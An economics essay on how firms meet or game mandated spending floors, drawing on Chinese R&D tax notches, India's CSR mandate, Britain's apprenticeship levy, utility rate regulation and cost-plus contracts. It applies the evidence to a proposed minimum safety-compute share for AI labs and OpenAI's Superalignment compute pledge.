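Suppose a law rewards firms that spend at least 3% of their sales on research. Firms may then pile up just above 3%, which economists call bunching. To measure it, an economist counts the firms in each narrow band of reported research spending as a share of sales. The law makes little difference far from 3%, so the economist fits a smooth curve through the counts there and uses it to estimate how many firms would have been near 3% without the law. If the curve predicts 200 firms between 2% and 3% but only 120 are there, and there are 80 more than predicted just above 3%, then about 80 firms moved up to the threshold.

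Bunching alone doesn't show that anyone cheated. An honest firm that would otherwise spend 2.5% will also raise its spending to 3% and stop there, since the law offers no reward for spending more. To find out whether the firms did more research, economists need a second figure, such as the costs a firm could most easily have relabelled.

### Research in China

From 2008, China taxed certified high-tech firms at 15% of their profits, compared with 25% for most others. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development. The share was 6% for firms with sales below 50 million yuan (about $8 million), 4% for those with sales between 50 and 200 million, and 3% for larger ones. A firm with profits of 100 million yuan owed 15 million in tax if it qualified and 25 million if it fell slightly short of the minimum.

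Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms bunched at 3%, 4% and 6%, and each size group bunched only at its own threshold. Before 2008, when every firm faced a 5% threshold, they had bunched at 5%. Large foreign-owned firms, which had other tax breaks until 2008, showed no clear bunching before that year but a clear spike at 3% afterwards. It is hard to explain all these patterns without the tax rule.

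In 2011 the programme raised reported research by about 25% among large firms in the affected range, 17% among medium firms and 10% among small ones. These averages include many firms that didn't respond to the programme. About half the large firms that could have joined stayed out, probably because of other conditions, such as the requirement that college graduates make up 30% of the workforce.

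Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, along with costs such as managers' salaries, travel and office equipment. Among large firms, these other administrative expenses drop abruptly at the 3% threshold, by 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the research a firm needed to qualify. Similar drops appear at 4% for medium firms and 6% for small firms, and no group shows a drop at another group's threshold. So it looks as though firms reported ordinary office costs as research.

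Some firms may instead have cut their overheads to pay for research, or started to record research they had previously overlooked. Chen and colleagues reran their analysis assuming that these innocent explanations accounted for a quarter of the drop, and their other estimates hardly changed.

To estimate relabelling, they built a model in which each firm chooses how much research to do and how much to relabel, and fitted it to the data for large firms. On average, 24.2% of the research that participating firms reported was relabelled. The share was about 4% at the tenth percentile and 42% at the ninetieth. Firms with few promising research projects relabelled the most.

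Most of the reported research was therefore real, but firms would have done much of it anyway. For example, a firm with sales of 1 billion yuan might report spending exactly 3% of that, or 30 million, on research. If it relabels the average share, about 22.7 million is real. In the model, the median participating firm did 16.4% more real research than it would have without the programme, which implies that this firm would otherwise have done about 19.5 million. The programme then raises its reported research by 10.5 million yuan but its real research by only 3.2 million. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it suggests that relabelling made up something like two-thirds of the increase a regulator would want to claim as a success.

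Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling a firm's real research raises its productivity by 9%, and that the programme raised productivity by 0.8% for the average firm in the affected range.

They found no sign that firms manipulated the denominator. A firm could have reached its threshold by understating its sales, but reported sales don't dip there. Firms also didn't exaggerate their sales to get into a larger size group with a lower threshold. The tax authority keeps invoices from each firm's business partners, and managers may not want to understate sales because their superiors judge them on sales. A cloud company's bills could give an auditor a similar check on a lab's total compute, though they wouldn't cover compute used for customers the lab had moved to a partner.

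### When a threshold beats a tax credit

Economists usually dislike thresholds because they affect firms unevenly. A 3% threshold gives a firm at 2.9% a very strong reason to spend slightly more, but gives no such reason to a firm at 0.5% or 8%. The standard alternative is a tax credit, which pays every firm a little for each extra unit of research.

Chen and colleagues used their model to compare the Chinese programme with a tax credit by how much tax revenue the government gives up for a given increase in real research. The programme scores about 2.5, where lower is better. A tax credit would score 0.15 if firms relabelled nothing. But if they relabelled the same 24% under the credit as under the programme, it would score 4.13, because the government would mostly be paying for relabelled spending. The two cost the same when relabelling under the credit is about 14%.

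Relabelling would probably be easier under a tax credit, because the tax authority would have to check every firm that claimed it. With a threshold, the authority can concentrate on the firms that apply. China required a special audit of these firms, and from 2008 national ministries took part in certifying them, which local officials had previously done alone.

In the model, a larger tax cut leads to more real research, but also to a larger fraction of relabelled spending, because it draws in firms with worse projects. Lowering the threshold from 3% to 2% draws in such firms too.

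### Two per cent of profits in India

India's rule is closer to a safety floor, because it applies to companies whether or not they want a reward. The Companies Act of 2013 required companies above certain sizes to spend at least 2% of their average profits over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR), in areas such as education, health or the environment. The rule covered any company with a net profit above 50 million rupees, then about $770,000. Until 2021 a company could instead explain why it had spent less.

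*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016 working paper, published in a journal in 2018) examines what happened when the rule took effect in the 2015 financial year. Most companies hadn't previously had to disclose their social spending, but the securities regulator had required the 100 largest to do so a year early. Of these, 55 had complete figures and made a profit in both years.

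The 45 companies that had spent less than 2% raised their spending from about 0.8% of profits to 1.5%. The ten that had spent 2% or more cut theirs from about 2.7% to 2.2%. Those ten had provided more than half of the total, and their cuts of 3.4 billion rupees offset 40% of the 8.5 billion that the other companies added. Total spending still rose by about a sixth.

Ten companies is a small group, and there were no exempt large companies to compare them with. The high spenders might have had an unusual year and then returned to normal. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this by looking at companies that had spent between 1% and 2%, also above the median. If high spending had been returning to normal, these companies should have cut back too, but they raised their spending by an average of 0.4 percentage points. The distribution of spending also went from widely scattered in 2014 to a large spike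 at 2% in 2015.

Two later studies found the same changes in other samples. Rajgopal and Tantri (2023) compared companies under the rule with exempt ones for about five years before and after its introduction, in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* Tantri (2023) gives that study's main figures in *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy*. The second study, *Beyond disclosure*, covered 119 large Indian companies up to 2018.

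| Average share of profits spent on CSR | Companies below 2% before the rule | Companies above 2% before the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dharmapala and Khanna | 0.8% → 1.5% | 2.7% → 2.2% |
| Tantri | 0.7% → 2.2% | 10.8% → 3.6% |
| *Beyond disclosure* | 0.55% → 1.40% (the group that stayed below 2%) | 6.01% → 3.34% |

The rule probably caused less than half of the fall from 10.8% to 3.6%. Exempt companies that had been high spenders also cut back sharply. Relative to them, high spenders under the rule cut their spending by about 30%. That is still a large effect, and the comparison with exempt companies makes the estimate more convincing than a before-and-after figure.

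Tantri reports that overall CSR spending rose by 82%. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), a brief on an earlier version of the same research, states that the rule reduced total spending, but the 33% fall it cites covers only firms that were high spenders before the rule. Tantri's figure is therefore more reliable, and Dharmapala and Khanna also found a rise.

### Why would a generous company cut back?

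One explanation is that companies had used voluntary spending to stand out. A company that gave 4% when its rivals gave nothing looked unusually responsible. Once its rivals had to give 2%, it would have needed to give much more to look as different, and may have decided this wasn't worth the money. Rajgopal and Tantri's data support this. The former high spenders increased their advertising by about 25%, an increase about equal to what they had cut from social spending.

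The official number may also have become the normal amount to spend. The Columbia brief quotes an executive as saying board discussions were now "not about what we do, but does it count as CSR". Dharmapala and Khanna also suggest compulsion may weaken people's own wish to do good. The studies can't separate these explanations.

Some of the fall in reported spending among high spenders may have come from a change in what counted as social spending. *Beyond disclosure* notes that companies had often included gifts to temples and political parties, and the law excluded these. The change in definition wouldn't explain why spending gathered at exactly 2%, though.

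*Beyond disclosure* is also the most favourable of these studies to the rule. It compared outside ratings of Indian companies' environmental and social conduct with those of similar foreign companies, and found that the Indian companies improved by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The improvement was largest at companies that went from below 2% to above it. It was much smaller at those that sent money to government projects or to trusts belonging to their controlling owners, and 36% of the sample used such trusts. Companies also did better if their social spending committee was independent and included an expert. Because companies chose how seriously to comply, those that improved most may have done so for other reasons. But the results suggest that many companies did more than complete the paperwork.

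### India makes the minimum binding

In the first year, only about a third of the large companies with usable data spent the full 2%. Nearly all the rest gave an explanation, often a weak one, such as difficulty finding good projects in time. In January 2021 India replaced the choice to spend or explain with a binding duty to spend (Conventus Law, 2021). A company that hasn't spent its full amount on a continuing project must now move the remainder into a special account within 30 days of the end of the year (Ropes & Gray, 2021).

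The fines are small relative to large shortfalls. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Shift In The Indian CSR Environment* gives the company's penalty as twice the amount it failed to transfer or 10 million rupees, whichever is less. A company that is 1 billion rupees short would therefore pay at most 1% of the shortfall. Individual officers also face smaller fines.

TaxGuru reports that a company that exceeds the minimum can now count the excess towards the next three years. This makes overshooting less wasteful for a company near the minimum, but it also lets a company that spends 3% this year spend 1% the next. All the studies above cover the period before these changes, so they can't show whether firmer enforcement raised spending or pulled more companies towards 2%.

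### Britain's apprenticeship levy

Since April 2017, British employers with a pay bill above £3 million have paid an apprenticeship levy of 0.5% on the excess, according to the management body CMI (2022). In England, the money goes into an account in the employer's name, which the employer can spend on apprenticeships with registered training providers. The levy raised £2.7 billion in its first full year, according to *Runaway training*, a report from the education think tank EDSK.

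An employer therefore loses the money unless it can classify some training as an apprenticeship. Suppose it pays £100,000 in levy and already spends £80,000 a year on courses for its managers. If it can get those courses approved as apprenticeships, it recovers £80,000 without training anyone new. CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, warned of this in June 2016, before the levy began.

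There is a lot of evidence that employers rebadged existing training as apprenticeships. EDSK found that £551 million went to management training and professional development courses. According to the National Audit Office, the government recognised that some employers used apprenticeships in place of training they would have provided anyway. In 2024, CIPD surveyed more than 2,000 organisations and concluded that the levy encouraged employers to rebadge existing staff's training, according to FM Business Daily's *New research highlights need to reclaim apprenticeships for young people* (2024). The Fabian Society's *Levying Up* (2025) reports that £430 million of levy money in 2023–24 went to people who already had a degree-level qualification.

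These sums show where the money went, but not how much of the training was new. A graduate can learn something useful on a course that the employer would never have paid for without the levy. CIPD also wants employers to be able to spend the levy on other kinds of training, which is a reason to read its criticism with some care.

Learning and Work Institute's *Flex and match* (2025) reports that apprenticeships have fallen by 34% since 2015–16, and by 40% among people under 19. Employers' overall investment in training has also kept falling, according to CIPD. But that decline began before the levy, and the government changed other apprenticeship rules at about the same time.

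However, total training hours per apprenticeship have risen. Employers that paid the levy also generally did better on new apprenticeships than similar employers that didn't pay it, including those that had trained no apprentices before. So the levy probably prevented some of the decline in new apprenticeships, though these figures also include rebadged management courses.

Bunching can't settle the matter, because an employer just above £3 million owes almost nothing and has little reason to stay below.

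The British government has responded by changing which training counts. In September 2024 it announced a Growth and Skills Levy to replace the existing levy, with shorter apprenticeships and more emphasis on younger people. Skills England's *Evidence on defunding of level 7 apprenticeships* (2026) explains that employers would have to pay for more of their master's-level apprenticeships themselves. This prevents some of the most obvious rebadging. The effect of allowing a wider range of training is less certain. An employer that can claim for an ordinary course no longer needs to disguise it as an apprenticeship, but may still be claiming for a course it always ran.

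### How much of the spending was new?

The only credible estimate of relabelling comes from China, and the best evidence of an overall increase in spending comes from India. In Britain, nobody can say with much confidence what employers would have done without the levy.

The Indian results also show a weakness in the bunching method. An economist who saw only the spike at 2% might assume that all the companies there had moved up, when some had come down. Dharmapala and Khanna could tell the difference because they followed the same companies from year to year. A regulator who sees every lab report 25% should likewise ask what share each lab started from.

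Enforcement worked best where it matched the likely kind of gaming. Invoices seem to have kept Chinese firms from inventing sales figures, but were less useful for deciding whether a manager's salary was a research cost. British employers must buy from registered providers, which gives some assurance that the training takes place, but not that it adds to what they would have provided anyway. Similarly, a rule that let labs donate compute to outside safety nonprofits would not increase total safety work if a lab cut its own safety research by the amount it donated.

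### A safety floor for a handful of labs

The Indian experience is most worrying for a low floor. Three labs with 100 units of compute each might spend 10%, 2% and 2% of it on safety. If the first lab cut its share to the minimum, a 5% floor would raise their combined safety compute only from 14 units to 15. If the first lab had twice as much compute as each of the others, the total would fall from 24 units to 20. In India, increases by dozens of companies outweighed cuts by a few, but with so few labs, one lab's decision could turn a gain into a loss.

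Labs might share the Indian companies' motive. A lab that uses its safety work to attract staff and customers gets less credit for it once the law requires every rival to report some. This would matter much less under a 25% floor, since no lab is known to be near 25%. Under a low floor, a regulator could reduce the risk by forbidding labs to devote less to safety than they did before, although a lab that expected such a rule would have a reason to devote less beforehand.

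The results from China are more encouraging about audits. A regulator overseeing five labs can examine each one far more closely than a tax authority can examine each of thousands of firms. It can also copy the test on administrative expenses. If a lab's safety compute jumps in the quarter when a floor takes effect, and its product testing or general model evaluation falls by the same amount, the auditor should ask whether the same people are still running the same experiments.

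That test needs accounts from before the floor takes effect, sorted into the same categories as later accounts. India's regulator could make a useful comparison because it required the largest companies to report a year early. Labs could provide a similar comparison through the verified disclosures that Lifland proposes, provided that the definition of safety research stays the same when the floor takes effect. If a regulator tightens the definition at the same time, a lab's reported share may fall even though its work hasn't changed, as may have happened with the Indian companies that gave to temples.

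The statistical method used in these studies won't work for AI labs, because five labs are too few to form a meaningful spike at the threshold. Even five years of quarterly reports would give only 100 figures, many of them closely related. A lab that reports 25.1% every quarter may be adjusting what it labels as safety, or it may just be good at planning.

The 24% estimate can't be applied to AI either. Relabelling should be easier in AI because labs and regulators haven't agreed on what safety research is, whereas research and office costs were established accounting categories in China. Chinese firms could also ignore the programme and pay the normal tax rate, but a compulsory floor would include the labs with the fewest good safety projects. In China, the firms with the fewest good research projects relabelled most.

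A lab might also have much further to go than the Chinese firms did. Most of the large Chinese firms that moved up to the 3% threshold started above about 0.9%, so they had to multiply their reported share by about three at most. A lab that spends 4% of its compute on safety would have to multiply its share by about six to reach 25%. In the Chinese model, the cost of relabelling rose quickly as the relabelled fraction grew, so a lab might be unable to close so large a gap by relabelling alone. It would then have to do more real safety work or pad what it already does, and neither the Chinese nor the Indian data show which it would choose.

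## Utility regulation and cost-plus contracts: evidence on padded costs

Economists have studied padding for decades in electric utilities, which recover most of their spending from customers. Utilities seem to buy more equipment than they should, and some have overpaid for fuel, but researchers disagree about how much. In the best recent study, most of the excess cost comes from generous profits allowed by regulators, and only a little from unnecessary equipment. A lab under a plain safety floor would pay for its own waste, so it would have much less reason to pad its costs than a utility does, unless a government began to repay safety costs.

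### How a regulated utility earns its profit

An electricity company usually has a local monopoly, so in the United States a state commission decides what it may charge. Netz (1998), in a survey of price regulation, describes the usual formula:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the power lines, plants and other equipment that the utility owns. The utility's profit comes from the return on this base. It also recovers its operating costs, such as wages and fuel, but earns no profit on them.

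Suppose the commission allows a return of 8% when investors would accept 7%. A new substation that costs $100 million then earns the utility $1 million a year more than its investors require. If the utility spends $100 million on repair crews, it only gets its money back. It will prefer the substation even when repair crews would prevent outages for less money.

The commission usually revises prices only every few years, in a hearing called a rate case. Between rate cases, the utility keeps whatever it saves, so it has some reason to control costs. The commission can also refuse to let the utility charge customers for imprudent investments. Netz notes that commissions did this with nuclear plants and let several utilities go bankrupt as a result.

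### The Averch–Johnson result

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, turned the preference for equipment into a formal model. The utility chooses capital K and labour L to maximise its profit,

R(K, L) − wL − cK

where R is revenue, w is the wage and c is the cost of capital, meaning the return that investors require. The regulator sets a limit s on the return, slightly above c:

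(R − wL) / K ≤ s

These letters are standard in this model, but in the earlier model of a lab's compute, K stood for capability research and S for safety compute.

When the limit binds, the utility's best choice maximises

R − wL − cK − λ(R − wL − sK)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. It is the extra profit the utility would make if the regulator let it collect one dollar more than the limit. Write R_K and R_L for the revenue from a little more capital or labour. The best choice of labour satisfies R_L = w, as it would in any other company. For capital, the condition is (1 − λ)R_K = c − λs. Capital and labour bring in revenue only by producing electricity, so R_K/R_L equals F_K/F_L, the ratio of the extra electricity each produces. Dividing one condition by the other gives

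F_K / F_L = c/w − [λ / (1 − λ)] × (s − c)/w

A company that minimised its costs would stop adding capital once another unit cost more than the labour it saved. A regulated utility continues past that point because each extra unit of capital also raises the profit it may keep.

Suppose the cost of capital is 8% and labour is measured in dollars, so that w = 1. Output is the square root of K × L, and the price falls by about 0.5% for each 1% rise in output. If the allowed return is 10%, λ is 0.7, and the formula gives 0.08 − (0.7/0.3) × 0.02 = 0.033. The utility therefore chooses its equipment as if capital cost 3.3% instead of 8%.

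| Allowed return | Capital | Labour per year | Avoidable cost per year | Profit above the cost of capital | Price (unregulated = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% (the limit has no effect) | $0.81 billion | $65 million | $0 | $129 million | 100 |
| 12% | $2.28 billion | $91 million | $16 million | $91 million | 71 |
| 10% | $3.00 billion | $100 million | $30 million | $60 million | 65 |
| 9% | $3.51 billion | $105 million | $42 million | $35 million | 61 |

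At a 10% return, the utility could produce the same electricity with $1.94 billion of capital and $155 million of labour, which would save $30 million a year. Customers are still far better off than under an unregulated monopoly, because the price is 35% lower.

The table shows that the bias does not shrink as the allowed return approaches the cost of capital, although this is commonly believed. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of university lecture notes, lists that belief among several false claims about the theory. When the allowed return equals the cost of capital, the utility earns the same whatever it does, so it has no reason to keep costs down.

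The model also doesn't generally predict that utilities will buy useless equipment. In the example, the extra capital still produces electricity, and the utility would lose money on a machine that did nothing. Buying useless or overpriced equipment, known as gold plating, is profitable only if selling more electricity would reduce the utility's revenue. This can happen because people don't use much more electricity when it gets cheaper.

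### Did utilities buy too much equipment?

The first tests came in the 1970s and mostly supported the theory. Courville (1974), in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*, compared American power plants and called the predicted result "strongly confirmed." Spann (1974), in *Rate of Return Regulation and Efficiency in Production*, also confirmed it. Petersen's *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (1975) tested the less obvious prediction in the table and found that lower allowed returns went with higher costs and a larger share of costs going to capital. This is better evidence than a finding that utilities own a lot of equipment, which they might do because their engineers prefer large plants.

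However, Netz cites a 1976 study by Boyes that found no support for the effect among American electric utilities. In Japan, one study found significant overinvestment at seven of nine utilities, while another found much weaker support in the same industry. Netz concludes that there is somewhat more evidence for the effect than against it. McKay (1978) objected that the early American tests ignored the particular features of the electricity industry. For example, engineers largely fix a plant's mix of capital and fuel when they design it, so an old plant may reflect the fuel prices they expected decades earlier.

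Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, studied four decades of American rate cases. They found that over the past three decades, regulators had allowed utilities' shareholders a return one to five percentage points above the estimated return those shareholders required. When the gap at a utility widened by one point, its capital grew by 3–4%, mostly through investment in local distribution grids. Total operating costs didn't clearly rise. This pattern fits capital bias, because a utility earns a return on capital but not on operating costs.

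*Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026), the newer version of the paper, puts the effect at 2–4%. It says that the rise in capital corresponds to a higher return, while the earlier version says that a higher return causes the rise. The newer wording is safer because a regulator who wants more investment may raise the return to get it.

These results fit the popular version of the theory better than the 1962 model. In the table, a higher allowed return leads to less capital, but Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that it leads to more. One likely reason is that a commission sets prices to cover whatever investment it approves. A utility's main obstacle is then getting projects approved, and it has more reason to seek approval when each project earns more.

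Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that customers pay about $7 billion a year in excess costs, with a range of $3–11 billion. About $6 billion comes from generous returns on equipment that the utilities would have owned anyway. The extra capital adds only about $1 billion, and some of that capital may be equipment that merely changed owners. They call the Averch–Johnson distortion a second-order effect on customers' bills.

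Utilities dispute that their returns are excessive. Concentric Energy Advisors' *Crossroads of Utility ROE* (2025) argues that the return on equity reflects the real cost of raising money from shareholders, so regulators shouldn't treat it as a source of savings. Nobody can observe that cost directly, but even the highest of Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's benchmarks tend to fall below the returns regulators allow, so it is hard to believe there is no excess.

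The incentive still matters, because utilities are asking for more money. PowerLines (2026) reports that over the past five years regulators approved 64% of the dollar value of requested rate increases, compared with 52% over the previous 20 years. It blames a system that rewards capital spending over efficiency. But the higher approval rate doesn't prove waste, because old grids need replacing and electricity demand is growing.

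Stricter auditing can backfire. *Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry* presents a model in which refusing to pay for some investments increases overinvestment in certain cases. The example in the table suggests how this could happen. If a regulator rejected a tenth of every project's cost regardless of merit, a 10% return would fall to 9%, and the utility would own more capital. Rejecting projects because they are wasteful is different, and the paper also cites work by Lyon in which after-the-fact reviews discourage large, risky projects.

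### Coal contracts and weak cost control

In the Averch–Johnson model, the utility buys too much equipment but still employs labour sensibly. A real utility may also bargain badly over fuel or keep more staff than it needs, because it can pass the cost on to customers. Laffont and Tirole explain that this is hard to stop because a regulator can see what a company spent, but not how hard it tried to spend less.

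In *When Does Regulation Distort Costs*, Cicala (2014) looked for padded costs in power plants' fuel purchases. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, many regulators let utilities pass fuel costs on to customers automatically, which left utilities little reason to bargain for lower prices. From the late 1990s, some states made utilities sell their plants or transfer them to unregulated affiliates that had to compete. Other states dropped similar plans after California's electricity crisis of 2000–01, so their plants stayed regulated and could be used for comparison.

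Deregulated plants paid 12% less for coal than they would have paid under regulation, a saving of about $1 billion a year. Gas plants had the same kinds of owners and went through the same reform, but the price they paid for gas didn't change. Cicala argues that regulators can easily check the price of gas, a standard product with published prices. Coal varies in quality and utilities buy it under confidential contracts, so a utility can justify a high price by pointing to the needs of a particular plant.

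The same study found signs of capital bias. Regulated plants were more likely to meet pollution rules by installing scrubbers, which remove sulphur, while deregulated plants were more likely to switch to low-sulphur coal. Scrubbers cost about $400 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $1,000–1,500 for an entire coal plant.

Han, Houde and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs*, reproduced the 12% saving but found that it depended on seven of the 87 deregulated plants, all owned by Commonwealth Edison in Illinois. With statistical methods less sensitive to extreme cases, the estimated saving was 3–5%, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. About two-thirds of the drop in Commonwealth Edison's coal prices came before it gave up its plants, and Han and colleagues attribute much of the drop to a contract that the company renegotiated in 1992.

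Cicala (2021), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs*, replied that these plants had been locked into expensive long-term contracts and paid market prices only after deregulation. Coal and gas plants generally cut what they paid for fuel by as much as they had been overpaying relative to their neighbours. Cicala sees no sense in excluding the plants with the most to gain.

Han and colleagues have the stronger argument about the average effect, because a reform can't have caused a contract renegotiation that happened years before it. But both sides accept that a few plants had been paying far too much for coal. Regulation may have allowed some utilities to keep very bad contracts while the typical utility paid reasonable prices. Han and colleagues also credit Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram (2007) with finding productivity gains at deregulated plants, which is further evidence of weak cost control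 under regulation.

### Why the US government won't pay cost plus a percentage

Governments have the same problem when they buy something whose cost nobody can predict, such as a new fighter aircraft. American law forbids federal agencies to repay a contractor's costs and add a percentage of those costs as profit. As the Supreme Court explained in *Muschany v. United States* (1945), the contractor's profit would then grow in proportion to its spending.

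Agencies may instead repay costs and add a fixed fee. By law, this fee generally can't exceed 10% of the estimated cost, or 15% for research and development. Because the percentage applies to the estimate, the contractor can't raise its fee by spending more later, but it has a reason to start with a high estimate.

The table compares four contracts for a job that should cost $100 million. Under the shared-overrun contract, the contractor pays 30% of any extra cost.

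| Contract | Profit if the job costs $100 million | Profit if it costs $120 million | Effect of each wasted dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost plus 10% | $10 million | $12 million | Gains 10 cents |
| Cost plus a fixed fee of $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | No effect |
| Cost plus a fee, with shared overruns | $10 million | $4 million | Loses 30 cents |
| Fixed price of $110 million | $10 million | Loss of $10 million | Loses $1 |

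A fixed price gives the contractor the strongest reason to save, but a price high enough for a contractor with high costs gives a large profit to one with low costs. The government can't easily set a separate price for each, because a contractor usually knows more than the government about how cheaply it can do the work. Laffont and Tirole, who point out this problem, recommend offering a choice of contracts, so that contractors who expect low costs choose something close to a fixed price while the others share their costs with the government.

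Fixed-price contracts don't work well for safety research, because a government can't specify a discovery in advance and a lab paid a fixed amount could save money by running worse experiments.

### Why a plain safety floor is different

A lab gains from padding its costs by a dollar if it gets back more than a dollar in repayment from others, extra profit the rule allows, and the work's own value to it. A contractor on cost plus 10% gets back $1.10, and an insurer may gain a larger margin in dollars. A plain compute floor provides neither repayment nor extra profit, so a lab that pads beyond the required share only loses money.

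A lab still has to reach the minimum share, and it would rather do so with work it can use. Salaries aside, suppose it needs another $100 million of safety compute. Padding existing experiments would return nothing. Research that makes its models both safer and better at following customers' instructions might be worth $60 million to the lab, for a net cost of $40 million. Research on whether models deceive their developers might be worth only $10 million commercially, for a net cost of $90 million. If all three count equally toward the share, a lab that cares only about cost will choose the instruction-following research. The likely problem is therefore too much safety research with commercial uses and too little of the kind customers won't pay for.

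Competition also limits waste. A monopoly utility can charge its customers for a bad coal contract, but a lab that raised its prices to pay for pointless experiments would lose customers to other labs. But if all labs face the same minimum, they can all raise prices somewhat to cover the ordinary cost of meeting it.

A floor on compute could still create a capital bias, since chips count towards the requirement and researchers don't. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $3 and the credit it earns towards the floor is worth $2 to the lab. The lab will then plan its safety research as if a GPU-hour cost $1, while researchers cost as much as before. If chips and researchers combine in the same way as capital and labour did in the utility example, the lab will use three times as many chips per researcher as it otherwise would, and the same research will cost about 15% more than necessary. An auditor might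 not object to any particular experiment, because every chip would contribute something.

A minimum safety share of the whole research budget would count a dollar the same whether it went to salaries or chips. But it would also bring back the problem of related parties charging inflated prices.

### When padding would pay again

A tax credit for safety research would restore part of the incentive to pad costs. With a 30% credit, the government pays 30 cents of each dollar spent, so the lab gains from any extra experiment worth more than 70 cents to it per dollar spent. Useless work still loses money unless several subsidies together cover its whole cost.

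Government contracts could do more harm. Defence contractors can already charge some of their own research to cost-reimbursed contracts as overhead. If a lab's safety research qualified and a fifth of its business came from such contracts, taxpayers would pay about 20 cents of every dollar of padding.

A contract that repaid the full cost of safety compute would be riskier, even with a fixed fee, because the cost in the accounts can be much higher than the cost of running one more chip. Most of a chip's cost is its purchase price. Suppose a lab records a GPU-hour at $3, but running an idle chip for that hour uses only 30 cents of electricity. The lab could run a pointless safety experiment on it, collect $3 and keep $2.70. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of a lab's compute is idle. At a lab that spends $16 billion a year on compute, that would be $1.1 billion of chip time, though some of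 it is downtime that nobody could use.

The gap would widen as chips got cheaper, unless the government kept lowering the rate it paid. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities wait longer to start a new rate case when their current return is favourable, and they recommend a fixed schedule of reviews. For AI chips, the reviews might have to come every few months. The government could also repay only part of the cost, so that the lab lost money on work it didn't value.

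A rule that caps capability research at a share of total spending could also reward waste. Under a 20% cap, every $4 of other spending permits another $1 of capability research. If a lab wasted the $4, the extra research would cost it $5 in total. It would do better to spend the $4 on serving customers at a loss. If the customers paid $3.60, the extra research would cost the lab only $1.40.

Averch and Johnson similarly predicted that a regulated company may expand into other regulated markets even at a long-run loss, because the equipment it uses there raises the total profit it is allowed to earn. They thought AT&T's behaviour in the telephone and telegraph business fitted this prediction, and warned that such a company could drive out competitors. A capped lab with wealthy investors could likewise undercut smaller companies that only run finished models, and each customer it won from them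 would let it do more capability research.

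## Case reports from AI labs: safety pledges and reported spending

No AI lab has yet had to meet a minimum safety share, so the industry's own evidence consists of a 2023 OpenAI pledge and figures that labs have chosen to publish. OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to research on controlling very advanced AI but, according to people who knew the work, delivered far less. Anthropic has published the only figure for safety's share of a lab's compute, and it can't be compared with OpenAI's 20%.

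### Twenty per cent of a 2023 total

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder, and Jan Leike, who had led the company's earlier alignment team. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they pledged that over the following four years the problem would get 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date".

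The words "to date" limit the pledge to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, although the company would keep adding chips. The schedule is much less clear. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, Kahn (2024) cites a source who said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

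The table shows what these readings would mean for an invented fleet that starts at 100 units of compute a year and doubles annually.

| Year starting | Whole fleet | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| July 2024 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2025 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| July 2026 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

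Over the four years, safety gets 5.3% of all the compute under the most generous reading and 1.3% under the other two. If the fleet quadrupled each year, as Anthropic's compute spending recently has, even 20 units would be 0.3% of it by the fourth year.

The growth rate of OpenAI's compute over the whole period isn't public, but it has been fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and a smaller share a year earlier, so its compute grew faster than the world's total during 2025.

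The South China Morning Post worded the pledge slightly differently from OpenAI, as 20% of the compute that the company "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include everything OpenAI bought in that time. On that reading, 20% of the growing fleet in the example would be 300 units over four years, compared with 80 on the most generous reading of OpenAI's own sentence and 20 on the others.

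OpenAI also didn't say whether "secured" covered chips it had ordered but not yet received. This could matter more than the schedule for a lab with long contracts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. A fifth of that is $160 billion, or about seven years of compute and infrastructure spending at Anthropic's rate in the second quarter of 2026, when it spent $5.56 billion, according to Gan.

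The numerator was also loosely defined. OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, not to the Superalignment team, and expected many other teams to contribute, including by scaling up new methods for use in products. Some of the work wasn't new. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports Leike's statement that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one. If that earlier team had already been using 3 units of compute a year, a promise of 5 would have added only 2.

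### Refused requests for chips

By May 2024 both leaders had left OpenAI. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team, which had existed for less than a year, and moving them to other jobs.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got much less, through the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between revisions, but OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

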